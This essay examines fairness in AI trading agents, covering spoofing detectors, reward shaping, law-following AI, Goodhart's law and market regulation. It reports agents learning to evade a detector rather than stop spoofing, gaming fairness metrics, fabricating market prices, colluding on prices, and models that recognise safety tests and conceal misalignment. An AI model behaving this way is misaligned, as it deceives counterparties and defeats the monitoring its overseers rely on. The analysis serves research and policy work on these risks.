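The reranking formula has two weaknesses. An action with a detector score of 1, meaning it is certain to complete a spoof, still has a weight of 1, so the agent can choose it. And if an action's table entry is negative, a high score makes the agent more likely to choose it. An entry of −2 normally gives a weight of 0.14, but a score of 0.9 raises this to 0.82. A firm would have to correct both weaknesses before using the method.

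Even so, both methods cut the detector score by at least 90%, and the guided agents kept about a third of the unrestricted agent's profit. They also avoided its rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted bids the agent should have cancelled. He concludes that the guided agents earned high profits "without learning to spoof".

### Did the guided agents stop spoofing?

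The main evidence that the agents stopped spoofing is the detector score, which their training was designed to lower. Byrd acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high score, and that guidance can only prevent behaviour the detector recognises. An agent trained to keep a detector's score low may learn to avoid detection rather than misconduct. A second detector not used in training would have been a fairer test.

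The guided agents' profits are a reason for doubt. They were about forty times those of the fixed honest rules and about fifty times those of the restricted learner. The nine slower order-book traders, the main victims of the spoofing, lost much less than with the unrestricted agent but far more than under honest trading. Each lost about $85,000 a day, compared with $1,776 when the learner could not spoof.

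Most of the reranked agent's profit probably came from behaviour that the detector scored as normal, because occasional spoofing would not explain it. An agent that followed the fixed spoofing rules on one day in twenty and the honest rules otherwise would have an average detector score of 0.042, about the same as the reranked agent's. But it would earn only about $2,900 a day, compared with $21,871 for the reranked agent.

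Some of that behaviour may have been honest. The guided agents could bid below the market price, and patient bidding is a legitimate way to buy more cheaply. Neither the fixed honest rules nor the restricted learner placed such bids, so the experiment can't show how much an honest trader would gain from them. One test would be to run the trained agents in a market without the order-book traders. If the profit disappeared, it would probably have come from misleading those traders.

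The reward-shaping formula also gives the agent little reason to become fully honest. If the detector gave its average score at every sale, the fixed spoofing rules would earn a shaped reward of about $7,700 a day, still fifteen times as much as the honest rules. The two would be equal only if the score were about 0.99. By the same rough calculation, the shaped agent's own behaviour was worth about $18,500, because it brought in a lot of money at a low detector score.

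A firm that wants certainty can remove the actions that make spoofing possible, as Byrd did with the restricted learner. This guarantee doesn't depend on a detector, but the restricted learner earned less than 1% of the unrestricted agent's profit, and a market maker could hardly work without cancelling orders.

### Who gained from the spoofing

The averages in the table, multiplied by the number of traders in each group, imply that the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The unrestricted agent made less than 1% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the value and random traders.

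Byrd suggests that these traders gained because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them, but this can't be the whole explanation. With the restricted learner, each value trader lost only $32 a day and each random trader made a profit, so neither group was being exploited much. Most of their gains must have come from trading with order-book traders who had been misled about demand.

This makes spoofing a difficult case for the fairness formulas that count traders' gains. A reward that included only the profits of the thousand slower traders would have encouraged the agent to spoof. The deception is illegal even though it helped a hundred times as many traders as it harmed. A rule against misleading orders also protects the order-book traders, even though they are the fastest and perhaps the richest in the market.

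### Training on the rule book

Byrd's method needs a separate detector for each kind of misconduct, and he recommends that firms combine several. Hall proposed a broader approach, based on a method the AI company Anthropic published in 2022 for training a language model on a "constitution", a written set of principles. The model assesses its own answers against the principles, and training moves it towards answers that comply. Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require an agent like Flo to use their rule book as its constitution.

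He was cautiously optimistic, because Anthropic had reported that its method made a model less harmful for a given level of helpfulness. But he doubted that regulators needed to make this compulsory, since trading managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. He also expected each firm to need its own version. Training would have to continue while the agent was in use, to correct any gap between its behaviour and what the regulator meant, and to stop it from forgetting the rules as it learned from new data.

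The proposal suits a language model better than a Q-learning agent, which receives numbers and can't read a rule book. For a Q-learning agent, someone would first have to turn each rule into a detector or a penalty, and that takes a lot of judgement. The European indicators, for example, are only reasons to look more closely, so a designer who penalised every one would punish some honest trading. A language model could weigh the circumstances, but it might also interpret an unclear rule in its owner's favour.

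The obvious way to run Hall's test of whether an agent values compliance or only avoids being caught is to compare its behaviour with and without monitoring. In the pricing experiments with language models, agents told that their behaviour would be monitored took less extra profit, which is the kind of difference the test should look for. But a model may detect that the unmonitored condition is also a test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed their misalignment.

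Byrd's agents do not represent the possibility of being caught, but a version of Hall's test still applies to them. Action reranking does not change the reward, so the agent's table can still record spoofing as profitable. If the firm switched off the detector, the agent would probably start spoofing again immediately. An agent trained by reward shaping has lower entries for spoofing, which would stay low at least until further training on unshaped profits raised them. That change would be a simple case of the forgetting that worried Hall.

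### Agents that refuse to break the law

Legal researchers have extended the idea from market rules to the law in general. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed that designers should make advanced AI agents refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this proposal starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. That law assumes that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law, so that employers can't profit from harm done by their staff. On this view, a trading program ordered to spoof should refuse, just as a human trader should.

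Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, also argue for using the law because, in a democracy, it comes from a public process that people can challenge. Companies currently write most of the principles that AI systems learn, often with little public input. The researchers treat obedience to the law as a minimum, to which designers can add other safeguards.

A trading firm would still have to choose which law the agent should follow. If an agent in Frankfurt trades futures in Chicago, the American rule depends on what it intended and the European one mostly on the effect of its orders. Kolt and colleagues mention the location of the agent, its servers, its owner or the people affected as possible criteria. The firm would be safest following the stricter rule at every point, but it would then give up some trades that are legal where they take place.

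The best objection to law-following AI is that legislators wrote the law for people. Kolt and colleagues accept that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems, and suggest that an agent could follow the rules that would apply if it were human. This works well for a rule against lying to customers, because the designer can compare what the agent told them with the facts. It is less help with spoofing, because whether a person who posts and cancels orders is guilty depends on their intent. To apply the same rule to an agent, the designer would still have to decide what intent means for an AI system.

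*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) offers a way round this. It treats AI agents as software and uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid, not as rules to apply to them directly. The harm in spoofing is that other traders act on demand that isn't real. A designer could therefore check whether the agent is better off when someone accepts its order. Honest bidders usually want to buy at the price they offer, but a spoofer makes money only if the bid attracts attention and goes unfilled. With a Q-learning agent, an engineer could compare the table entries that follow a filled order with those that follow a cancelled one.

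This would not settle every case, because honest market makers also lose money on some filled orders, especially when they trade with someone better informed. The engineer would have to compare averages over many orders, but would not need a theory of what a program intends and would not label an agent a spoofer merely because it cancels often.

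## Why fairness is hard to specify for an agent that finds its own strategies

People can test for spoofing by checking whether an agent is better off when someone accepts its order, because they already know what spoofing is and whom it harms. But an agent that finds its own strategies may treat people unfairly in ways nobody has described yet. Whether it is fair can also depend on the sequence of its actions, facts it cannot see and what other agents do.

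### Examples without a definition

Byrd describes spoofing as having examples but "no programmable definition". The same is true of unfairness in general. Suppose a firm trains a detector on hundreds of unfair trades, including spoofs, lies to customers and inflated quotes to customers with nowhere else to trade. Its market-making agent then learns to earn more by taking half a second longer to answer small brokers and withdrawing the quote if the price moves against it during the delay. The agent has placed no fake orders, told no lies and offered everyone the same prices. Nothing in the detector's training data resembles this strategy, so the detector's score for it is little better than a guess.

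Agents learn a rule much more reliably when a program can check it, but nobody can write a program that checks whether a half-second delay is fair. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a language model negotiated sales of several products. It had to write its offers in a set format, never quote a price below cost and match each buyer with one product. Any breach brought a reward of −1. The violation rate fell from 43.3% to 1.3%, mostly within the first 15 training steps. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports similar success in teaching a buyer to stay within its budget.

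Unwanted tactics can also come from the training examples. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to haggle over second-hand goods. After the model learned to imitate example negotiations, the share of its messages citing market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The simulation gave the buyer no information about market prices, so the model made some of them up.

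Once someone notices a tactic like this, the designer can forbid it. For example, a program could compare every claim about market prices with the information the agent had received. But unless the tactic shows up in testing, the agent will already have used it on customers by the time anyone notices it.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts. Both have gaps, for similar reasons. A complete contract would specify what someone earns for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not mention rotten peas, or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

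Courts and shared norms help people fill such gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Similarly, a human broker asked by a client for "the best price for these shares" knows not to start a false takeover rumour.

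Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want agents that can predict which actions a community would condemn, and that treat this condemnation as a penalty, much as a person feels guilt. They consider writing the community's norms into the agent as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary too much with the situation. For example, nobody will care if an agent breaks a vase while carrying boxes of medical equipment that patients urgently need.

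Language models have made it more realistic to predict what people will condemn, because they are trained on a great deal of writing about it. Getting them to count condemnation as a reason not to act is a separate problem. The vending-machine agents stopped judging refund requests on their merits when doing so cost them money. Norms are also least settled for the newest trading practices. A court may take years to rule on the half-second delay, and the agent could repeat it thousands of times a day until then.

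### Fair steps, unfair sequences

Byrd gives an example of how the same eight actions can amount to spoofing in one order but not in another:

- **Spoofing:** buy shares, place three bids just below the best bid, sell the shares, cancel the three bids.
- **Not spoofing:** place a bid, cancel it, sell shares, place two bids, buy shares, cancel the two bids.

The spoofer's bids are in the book when it sells, so they can raise the price it receives. In the harmless sequence, the agent has no bids in the book when it sells. It has two bids there when it buys, but these could only raise the price it pays.

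A penalty for any one of these actions would punish honest traders too, so the designer has to score whole sequences. An agent could escape Byrd's 20-action detector if it took more than 20 actions between placing the fake bids and selling.

The agent also needs a record of what it has done. Suppose half of its sales follow fake bids, and each of those sales brings a £10 penalty. If its state doesn't show whether it has bids in the book, the agent learns only that selling costs an extra £5 on average. It will sell less often, but it can't learn which sales to avoid.

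A longer record helps with both problems but makes learning harder. With six possible actions, there are 36 sequences of two actions and more than three million billion sequences of 20.

### Facts the agent cannot observe

Suppose two clients each ask to sell £50,000 of the same bond to a dealer's agent. One is a fund adjusting its portfolio, and the other is a retired couple who need the money by Friday. If fairness depends on need or vulnerability, the agent should treat them differently, but their requests look identical. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call facts like the couple's need for money non-contractible, because the people enforcing a contract can't observe or verify them.

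The agent could ask the clients about their circumstances, but they have good reason not to answer. If the retired couple told the agent what it needs to know to be considerate to them, it could use the same information to exploit them. In another of Hua and colleagues' simulations, 62% of an untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it could pay. After training, the buyer almost never revealed either, which made sense because a seller that knows a buyer's limit can charge that much.

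Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay workers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The garage can easily count repairs but can't easily check whether they were necessary, so mechanics have an incentive to mislead customers about what needs fixing. Weaker rewards for what the employer can measure may therefore produce better work overall.

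A trading firm could apply this by capping the profit that counts towards the reward. If only the first 2p of the spread counts, an agent gains nothing by charging a desperate client 4p. The cap protects the couple even if the agent knows nothing about them. But it can't give them better terms than the fund gets, even if fairness requires that.

### Unfairness that no single agent causes

Suppose five dealers' agents each learn to reject a small charity's orders because they earn too little. Each dealer is free to refuse, but when all five do, the charity is shut out of the market. An engineer inspecting any one agent would find nothing wrong, because its refusal would do little harm if the other four accepted the orders.

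Prices can also rise because of how agents interact, even if none of them punishes a rival for undercutting. Suppose two market makers with no costs can charge a customer any whole number of pence from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the cheaper one. One market maker, L, gradually learns which price earns it the most. The other, R, ignores its rival and charges 4p or 10p with equal probability.

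If L charges 3p, it wins every customer and earns 3p on average. If it charges 9p, it wins only half of them but earns 4.5p on average, so it settles on 9p. Customers then pay an average of 6.5p, although competition would have brought the price close to 1p. R earns 2p per customer, which is more than it would get from a price war.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. L can use any algorithm that does at least as well in the long run as the best single price would have done. If R then earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue. Their numerical evidence suggests that prices can reach about 74% of the monopoly level.

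Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because one seller is behaving competitively and the other isn't. In the example, R is at fault, because whenever it charges 10p against L's 9p it earns nothing, although 8p would have won the customer. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a way to audit sellers' pricing data for missed profits of this kind, which economists call calibrated regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that if both sellers have almost no calibrated regret, the average price becomes competitive. The audit can therefore trace some high prices to one seller's policy, but it would not help the charity, because the dealers turn it away to avoid losing profit.

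Designers can also prevent some of these outcomes by limiting what an agent observes, as Dou and colleagues did when they hid past prices from their speculators. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion depends strongly on the information that algorithms use to set their prices. The starting values in an agent's table also matter. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that some of them are certain to lock Q-learning firms into high prices, although nobody has told the firms to collude.

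One well-behaved agent may improve the whole market. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated price war in which none of the ordinary firms survived. When the market included one firm trained to keep it stable, 68% of the others survived. But the trained firm helped them survive by providing a price floor, which may benefit sellers at their customers' expense.

### When the fairness measure becomes the target

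According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, explains that people have limited time and resources for measuring what they care about, so any measure leaves something out. Competitors then concentrate on the measure and neglect the rest. A trading agent with a fairness term in its reward will likewise concentrate on that term and neglect the aspects of fairness it leaves out.

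Suppose private investors pay a market maker's agent 4p a share and funds pay 2p. The designer wants the private investors to get a better deal, so the agent's reward includes a large penalty for any gap between the two groups' average returns. Assume that returns differ only because of these charges and that everyone keeps trading under any of the charges below.

| | Private investors pay | Funds pay | Gap | Agent earns from one share of each |
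|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 4p | 2p | 2p | 6p |
| What the designer wanted | 2p | 2p | 0 | 4p |
| What the agent learns | 4p | 4p | 0 | 8p |

The agent equalises average returns by charging the funds more, which leaves the funds worse off and the private investors no better off.

The designer might then forbid the agent to charge either group more than before. Suppose half of the private investors trade 10 shares each and the other half trade 1,000, and the measure gives every investor equal weight. The agent can charge the small investors nothing and the large ones 4p a share, for an average of 2p. For each pair of one small and one large investor, this costs the agent 40p, whereas charging both 2p a share would cost it £20.20. The measure again shows perfect equality, but nearly all of the private investors' shares still trade at the old price.

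Designers can make this kind of evasion harder by using several measures, including what each client actually pays and the gaps between groups. They can also keep one measure out of training and use it only for checks. The check stops working if they retrain the agent until it passes, because that measure has then become a target too.

### Constraints that wear off

An agent that continues to learn after training can lose its constraints. Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned from penalties that misleading a client is worth −£5, while honest trading is worth £2. The firm then deploys it without the penalties, and misleading a client now earns £10. If the learning rate is 0.1 and later rewards don't matter, the first attempt raises the agent's estimate for misleading a client from −£5 to −£3.50. After six attempts the estimate reaches £2.03, and the agent prefers misleading clients to trading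 honestly. An agent that still explores at random could easily make six attempts.

Later training can also unintentionally damage what a language model has already learned. Hua and colleagues trained one model on several negotiation tasks in turn. Its score for haggling over second-hand goods fell from 0.61 to 0.49 while it was learning other tasks, then rose to 0.54 when it practised haggling again. This is only an analogy for losing a fairness constraint, because haggling is a skill.

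El and Zou found more direct evidence in election campaigns. They trained the same two models to win votes from simulated voters, again with instructions to stay truthful. The share of campaign statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama and from 5.7% to 7.2% for Qwen. With 1,024 candidates, the increases amount to only about 14 and 16 statements, so either could be due to chance.

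Some developers train away a model's tendency to be agreeable. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a model to bargain for profit and recommends the method for creating agents that "prioritize utility over politeness". This is reasonable for a model that gives in too easily, but a firm would need to check that the training hadn't also made the model more willing to deceive people.

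The simplest protection is to stop the agent from learning once it is in use, but then it can't adapt when the market changes. A firm that needs the agent to keep learning can leave the penalties in place and repeat the original fairness tests after every update.

### Learning fairness from people's judgements

Instead of defining fairness, a designer could train the agent on human feedback, as developers do with language models. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, explain how people's choices between two outputs, A and B, become a reward. A reward model learns to give each output a score, r, so that

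probability of choosing A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 73% of people think quoting everyone the same price is fairer than quoting each client a personalised price. The uniform quote then scores about one point higher. The agent trains on these scores as it would on profit.

This method works best when most people agree and know the relevant facts. The Canadian surveys met both conditions in the case of the landlord who raised the rent, because respondents knew what he had learned about his tenant and nearly all of them thought he was unfair. But a person who sees only a list of orders and cancellations can't tell what an agent knew about its client.

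The agent may also learn to please the judges instead of being fair. Stanczak and colleagues mention that a model trained to be helpful may write longer answers because they score better, even if they are no more useful. A trading agent could similarly learn to give persuasive explanations for a wide spread.

The designer also has to decide whose judgements count, and that choice can largely settle which quote is rated fairer. Suppose 90% of private investors consider the uniform quote fairer, but only 10% of professional traders do. If half the judges come from each group, the two kinds of quote receive the same score, even though most people in each group think one is fairer than the other. With four private investors for every professional trader, 74% of the judges favour the uniform quote, and it scores about a point higher.

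Sometimes no set of scores can represent what the judges think. Suppose three people rank equal prices, equal shares and reference prices from fairest to least fair:

| Judge | Fairest | Second | Least fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Equal prices | Equal shares | Reference prices |
| Ben | Equal shares | Reference prices | Equal prices |
| Carla | Reference prices | Equal prices | Equal shares |

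Suppose two of three people consider equal prices fairer than equal shares, two consider equal shares fairer than reference prices, and two consider reference prices fairer than equal prices. The best a reward model can do is give all three standards the same score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a related result from economics, that individual preferences alone cannot produce a coherent measure of social welfare. People also have to decide collectively which values to pursue.

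A firm could train a separate reward model for each group and require the agent to reach a minimum score on each. This would rule out actions that one group strongly objects to, but it might leave the agent no acceptable way to quote a price. Stanczak and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to help set its objectives. Their participation would make the objectives more legitimate, but they would still need a way to settle their disagreements.

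### What a perfect optimiser could not solve

Unfair sequences and fading constraints are partly problems of imperfect learning, so better training would help. A perfect optimiser, which always found the highest-scoring policy, would correctly account for every penalised sequence of actions and every rule that remained in its objective. The designer would still need a detector that recognised the unfair sequences.

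Perfect optimisation would make Goodhart's law more of a problem. An ordinary agent might never discover that it could close the gap in returns by overcharging funds, but a perfect optimiser would find this immediately, along with every unfair strategy the designer had forgotten to prohibit. A model that predicted what people would condemn could cover many of these cases, but the optimiser would then look for profitable actions where the prediction was wrong.

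Perfect optimisation would not reveal hidden facts or prevent harmful interactions either. If the fund and the retired couple sent identical requests, even a perfect optimiser could not tell them apart. If serving the charity lost money, five perfect profit-maximisers would all turn it away, so someone would have to change their incentives or require at least one of them to accept its orders.

Optimisation also could not settle whether private investors or professional traders were right about personalised quotes. Someone has to choose, and the agent's owner has a conflict of interest because they profit from charging each client as much as possible.

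## Whether fairness belongs in the agent or in the market

If an agent's owner has a conflict of interest, someone else could decide what counts as fair. Legislators and exchanges could write the rules and let agents maximise profit within them. Regulators could hold the firm responsible for whatever its agent does and let the firm choose how to comply. Or designers could build agents that follow fairness norms even where no rule requires it.

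### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* is the best-known defence of keeping social goals out of a firm's objective. Friedman argued that a manager works for the firm's owners. If she spends the firm's money on a goal they didn't choose, she in effect taxes them, or taxes customers through higher prices or staff through lower wages. Nobody elected her to do this, and she may not know whether the spending will do any good. Friedman wanted governments to make such decisions, though owners could still give away their own profits.

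A serious objection to fairness terms in a reward is that a designer who sets α, or decides how much a client's gains should count, is redistributing other people's money on her own judgement. Legislators at least answer to voters. A law also binds every firm, so no firm loses business by obeying it.

Governments can deal with some distributive unfairness through tax. The seller whose agent gains 1 at a price of 61 and 39 at a price of 99 would keep 0.75 or 29.25 after a 25% tax on gains. The agent would still aim for 99, and the government could give the revenue to whoever it thinks should have it. But a tax like this does not deter deception, because a dishonest strategy that earned more before the tax still earns more after it.

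Friedman wanted firms to compete "without deception or fraud" and to respect ethical custom as well as the law. A human manager already knows those customs when she takes the job, but a Q-learning agent doesn't. So even on Friedman's view, rewarding an agent only for return isn't enough unless the rules of the market catch every deception.

### Trading in batches

An exchange can sometimes remove an unfair advantage by changing how it matches orders. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions.

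An ordinary order book handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.02 when public news makes them worth £10.10. It sends a cancellation, and nine equally fast firms send orders to buy. Nine times out of ten, the market maker loses this race and sells its shares for 8p less than they are worth, even though the other firms knew nothing that it didn't. To cover such losses, it quotes a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

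Budish and his co-authors found evidence of these races in two investments that track the same index of 500 American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices moved almost in step over an hour but were almost uncorrelated over a thousandth of a second, so a fast trader could often profit by buying one and selling the other. As firms spent heavily on speed, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

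In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. The market maker in the example would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine firms would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards £10.10. Being a ten-thousandth of a second faster than everyone else would help only if the news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, which would happen about one time in a thousand.

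Later work suggests that the savings could be worthwhile. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders and cancellations. They found that races made up about a fifth of trading in the shares of the hundred largest companies, and estimated that eliminating them would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. The estimate is based on continuous trading, not on results from an exchange that had switched to batches.

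Batch auctions would probably make the market both fairer and more efficient, without giving any agent a new objective. But they deal mainly with speed, so two market makers that have learned to keep their spreads at 4p could continue to do so in every auction. Exchanges also make money by selling fast connections, so they may not adopt batch auctions unless a regulator makes them.

### Holding the firm responsible

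A regulator can't foresee every tactic an agent might learn, but the firm that uses the agent is better placed to watch for them. It chose the model and the reward, can read the logs, and can switch the agent off. If the firm has to pay for any harm, victims have someone to sue, and the firm has a reason to find the cheapest safeguard that works, whether that is a detector, a cap on rewarded profit or a shorter list of permitted actions.

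The FCA has mostly taken this approach. Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI. Six days later Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, called for senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. The FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses could be especially useful against learned misconduct, since other firms could look for the same tactic before it harmed their own customers.

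According to Mondaq, competition authorities have consistently held businesses liable for their automated systems, even when the businesses claimed not to know how the algorithms worked. In 2016, for example, the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian booking platform that capped travel agents' discounts at 3%. It ruled that travel agents who knew about the cap could be liable for collusion, even without an explicit agreement.

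None of these precedents involved agents that had learned to hold back by themselves, as the speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulation did. The violations that authorities found or alleged in Mondaq's examples involved agreements, shared information or prices that a manufacturer imposed on shops. When agents learn to hold back by themselves, there may be no knowledge to attribute to the firm.

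Liability also works poorly when no single firm is at fault. A court could hardly order one of five dealers to compensate the charity that all five had turned away. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as its owner intended. The committee also found that liability and compensation remain unsettled when automated transactions go wrong.

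### Asking the agent to hold back

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on kindness. He sets out his market failures approach in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), starting by asking why society lets firms pursue profit. Trying to take a rival's customers would be unpleasant behaviour in most of life, but it is acceptable in business because competition, under the right conditions, produces efficient results.

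That justification doesn't cover profit from market power, from a customer's ignorance or from costs that fall on outsiders, because these market failures stop competition from being efficient. Ideally the law would prevent all of them, but laws are blunt, expensive to enforce and slow to change. Heath concludes that firms must not exploit the gaps in the law. He compares this to sport, where players try hard to win but shouldn't use a loophole that defeats the purpose of the game.

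Heath wrote about firms and their managers, but his argument also applies to trading agents. An agent that followed a norm against exploiting market failures could still beat its rivals through better research or a lower price. It could not post misleading orders, keep its spread wide because its rivals do the same, or charge more to a client who has nowhere else to go. The norm would apply when the agent trades, whereas a court might rule years later. It would also cover tactics that nobody has described yet, if the agent could recognise them as market failures.

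Heath's approach gives designers less help with distribution, which he, like Friedman, leaves largely to the state. It is also unclear whether the approach allows a seller to use market power to charge Ann 99 and Ben 69, since this raises the total gain. An agent told to avoid market failures would have to decide whether the norm forbids market power itself or only the waste that usually comes with it.

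A more general difficulty, from the economic theory of the second best, is that correcting one of several market failures can make the result worse. For instance, a monopolist that pollutes also produces too little, which limits the pollution. If it behaved competitively, its customers would gain but pollution would increase. An agent that followed Heath's norm one failure at a time could do harm in the same way, and it would rarely know enough about the whole market to tell whether it was doing so.

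### What competition does to a fair agent

Suppose two trading firms each start with £100 million, and a legal but unfair tactic, such as the half-second delay in answering small brokers, would raise either firm's annual return from 8% to 10%. One firm's agent refuses to use the tactic, while the rival's agent uses it. The table compares the two firms after ten years if both reinvest all their profits.

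| What happens | Fair firm | Rival | Fair firm's share of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | £216m | £259m | 45% |
| Each year, investors move 10% of the fair firm's capital to the rival | £75m | £415m | 15% |
| A rule stops both firms from using the tactic | £216m | £216m | 50% |
| Customers bring the fair firm business worth another 3 points a year | £284m | £259m | 52% |

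The lower return alone does fairly little damage. Most of the loss comes from investors who move their money to a better-performing rival. In a real market, price impact would probably slow the rival as it grew, so it might never take over completely.

Selection inside a firm could be much faster. If engineers test two versions of an agent for a week and keep whichever earns more, they may discard the fair version before any investor has seen a result. The firm can avoid this by setting the fairness requirement first and comparing profits only among the versions that meet it.

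Agents may also become less fair when they deal with agents that behave badly. The vending-machine agents tended to respond to misconduct with misconduct of their own, and a trading agent that did the same would stay fair only as long as its rivals did.

A binding rule solves the problem in the table because the rival must give up whatever the fair firm gives up. This supports Friedman's preference for law, and it gives anyone who wants agents to observe norms a reason to want regulators to make the most important ones compulsory. Regulators can write rules only against tactics they already know about, so agents still have to restrain themselves until a rule exists.

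### When fairness pays

The last row of the table depends on customers noticing how the agent treats them and being able to leave. Suppose overcharging a client brings in an extra £200 today, and the client normally provides £100 of profit a month. Counting only the next year's profit of £1,200, overcharging pays if the chance of losing the client is below one in six. The chance is probably higher than that for a client who checks prices elsewhere, but a retired couple selling one bond has no future business for the agent to lose.

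Private investors rarely know whether a market maker has treated them well, because they see one price at a time. A broker that sends thousands of orders can compare market makers and move its business to the fairest. This helps investors only if the broker acts in their interest, and a broker that receives payments from a market maker may keep sending it orders even when others are fairer.

Regulators could make fairness more profitable by requiring firms to publish what different groups of clients pay. Unlike a ban, this would leave firms free to choose their own policies, although they could learn to improve only the published figures. The agent's training would also need to count the business that overcharging loses months later. Otherwise the agent might keep learning to overcharge even when fairness would earn the firm more over the year.

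### What authorities had proposed by late 2026

Official concern grew quickly. In October 2025, Hall told British MPs that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank found a problem, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators. A year later, the British finance minister asked the Financial Policy Committee to consider the risks from frontier models and agentic applications (Legal 500, *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee*, 2026).

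Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had discussed possible safeguards in a speech on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she worried that agents reacting in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. The Bank hoped the simulations in Project Logos would show which features of an agent's design cause such herding.

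Two of the safeguards Breeden wanted the simulations to explore belong to different positions. One was a market-wide limit, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would restrict or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. This market rule would work whatever the agents' objectives were. The other was to include public policy objectives in the agents' own objective functions, which is the third position. She raised both as research questions and didn't commit the Bank to either.

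She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report of the speech, she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, and she insisted that a human must be responsible for the model. Under this second position, the responsible person would have to answer for decisions that nobody had approved individually, which is much more demanding for managers than signing off each trade.

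Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. His 2024 proposal had combined the second and third positions, because he wanted agents to learn the regulators' rules and managers to remain responsible for the agents.

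Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar worries five days after Hall's speech, warning that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* quotes him as saying that "we also need to guard against" collusion and manipulation, but the quoted remark does not specify who should do this.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has warned that advanced pricing systems may learn to coordinate if they are designed to maximise profit. As Mondaq explains, the British ban on anti-competitive agreements doesn't cover tacit coordination, because it requires a common understanding between people. But the CMA can investigate a whole market without evidence of wrongdoing and impose remedies, including ordering a company to sell part of its business. This power fits the view that fairness belongs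 in the market, since it can change the market's structure without blaming a firm or retraining an agent. Fining a firm for what its pricing software did is closer to the view that fairness belongs in the agent.

Most of the financial authorities' proposals are about stability. A circuit breaker might stop a crash, but it wouldn't help a client who pays 4p instead of 2p when the market is calm. Putting public policy into an agent's objective could help that client only if the policy covered fair treatment as well as stability.

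### What divides the three positions

People who trust market rules tend to think the rules can cover most of the misconduct that matters. This is plausible for known forms of deception but less so for learned tactics, because an agent that searches for profit will concentrate on tactics that no rule forbids. Rule-makers can respond by changing the structure of the market, for example by introducing batch auctions. An exchange that used them wouldn't need to predict which speed tactic an agent would discover, because the auctions remove most of the advantage of speed.

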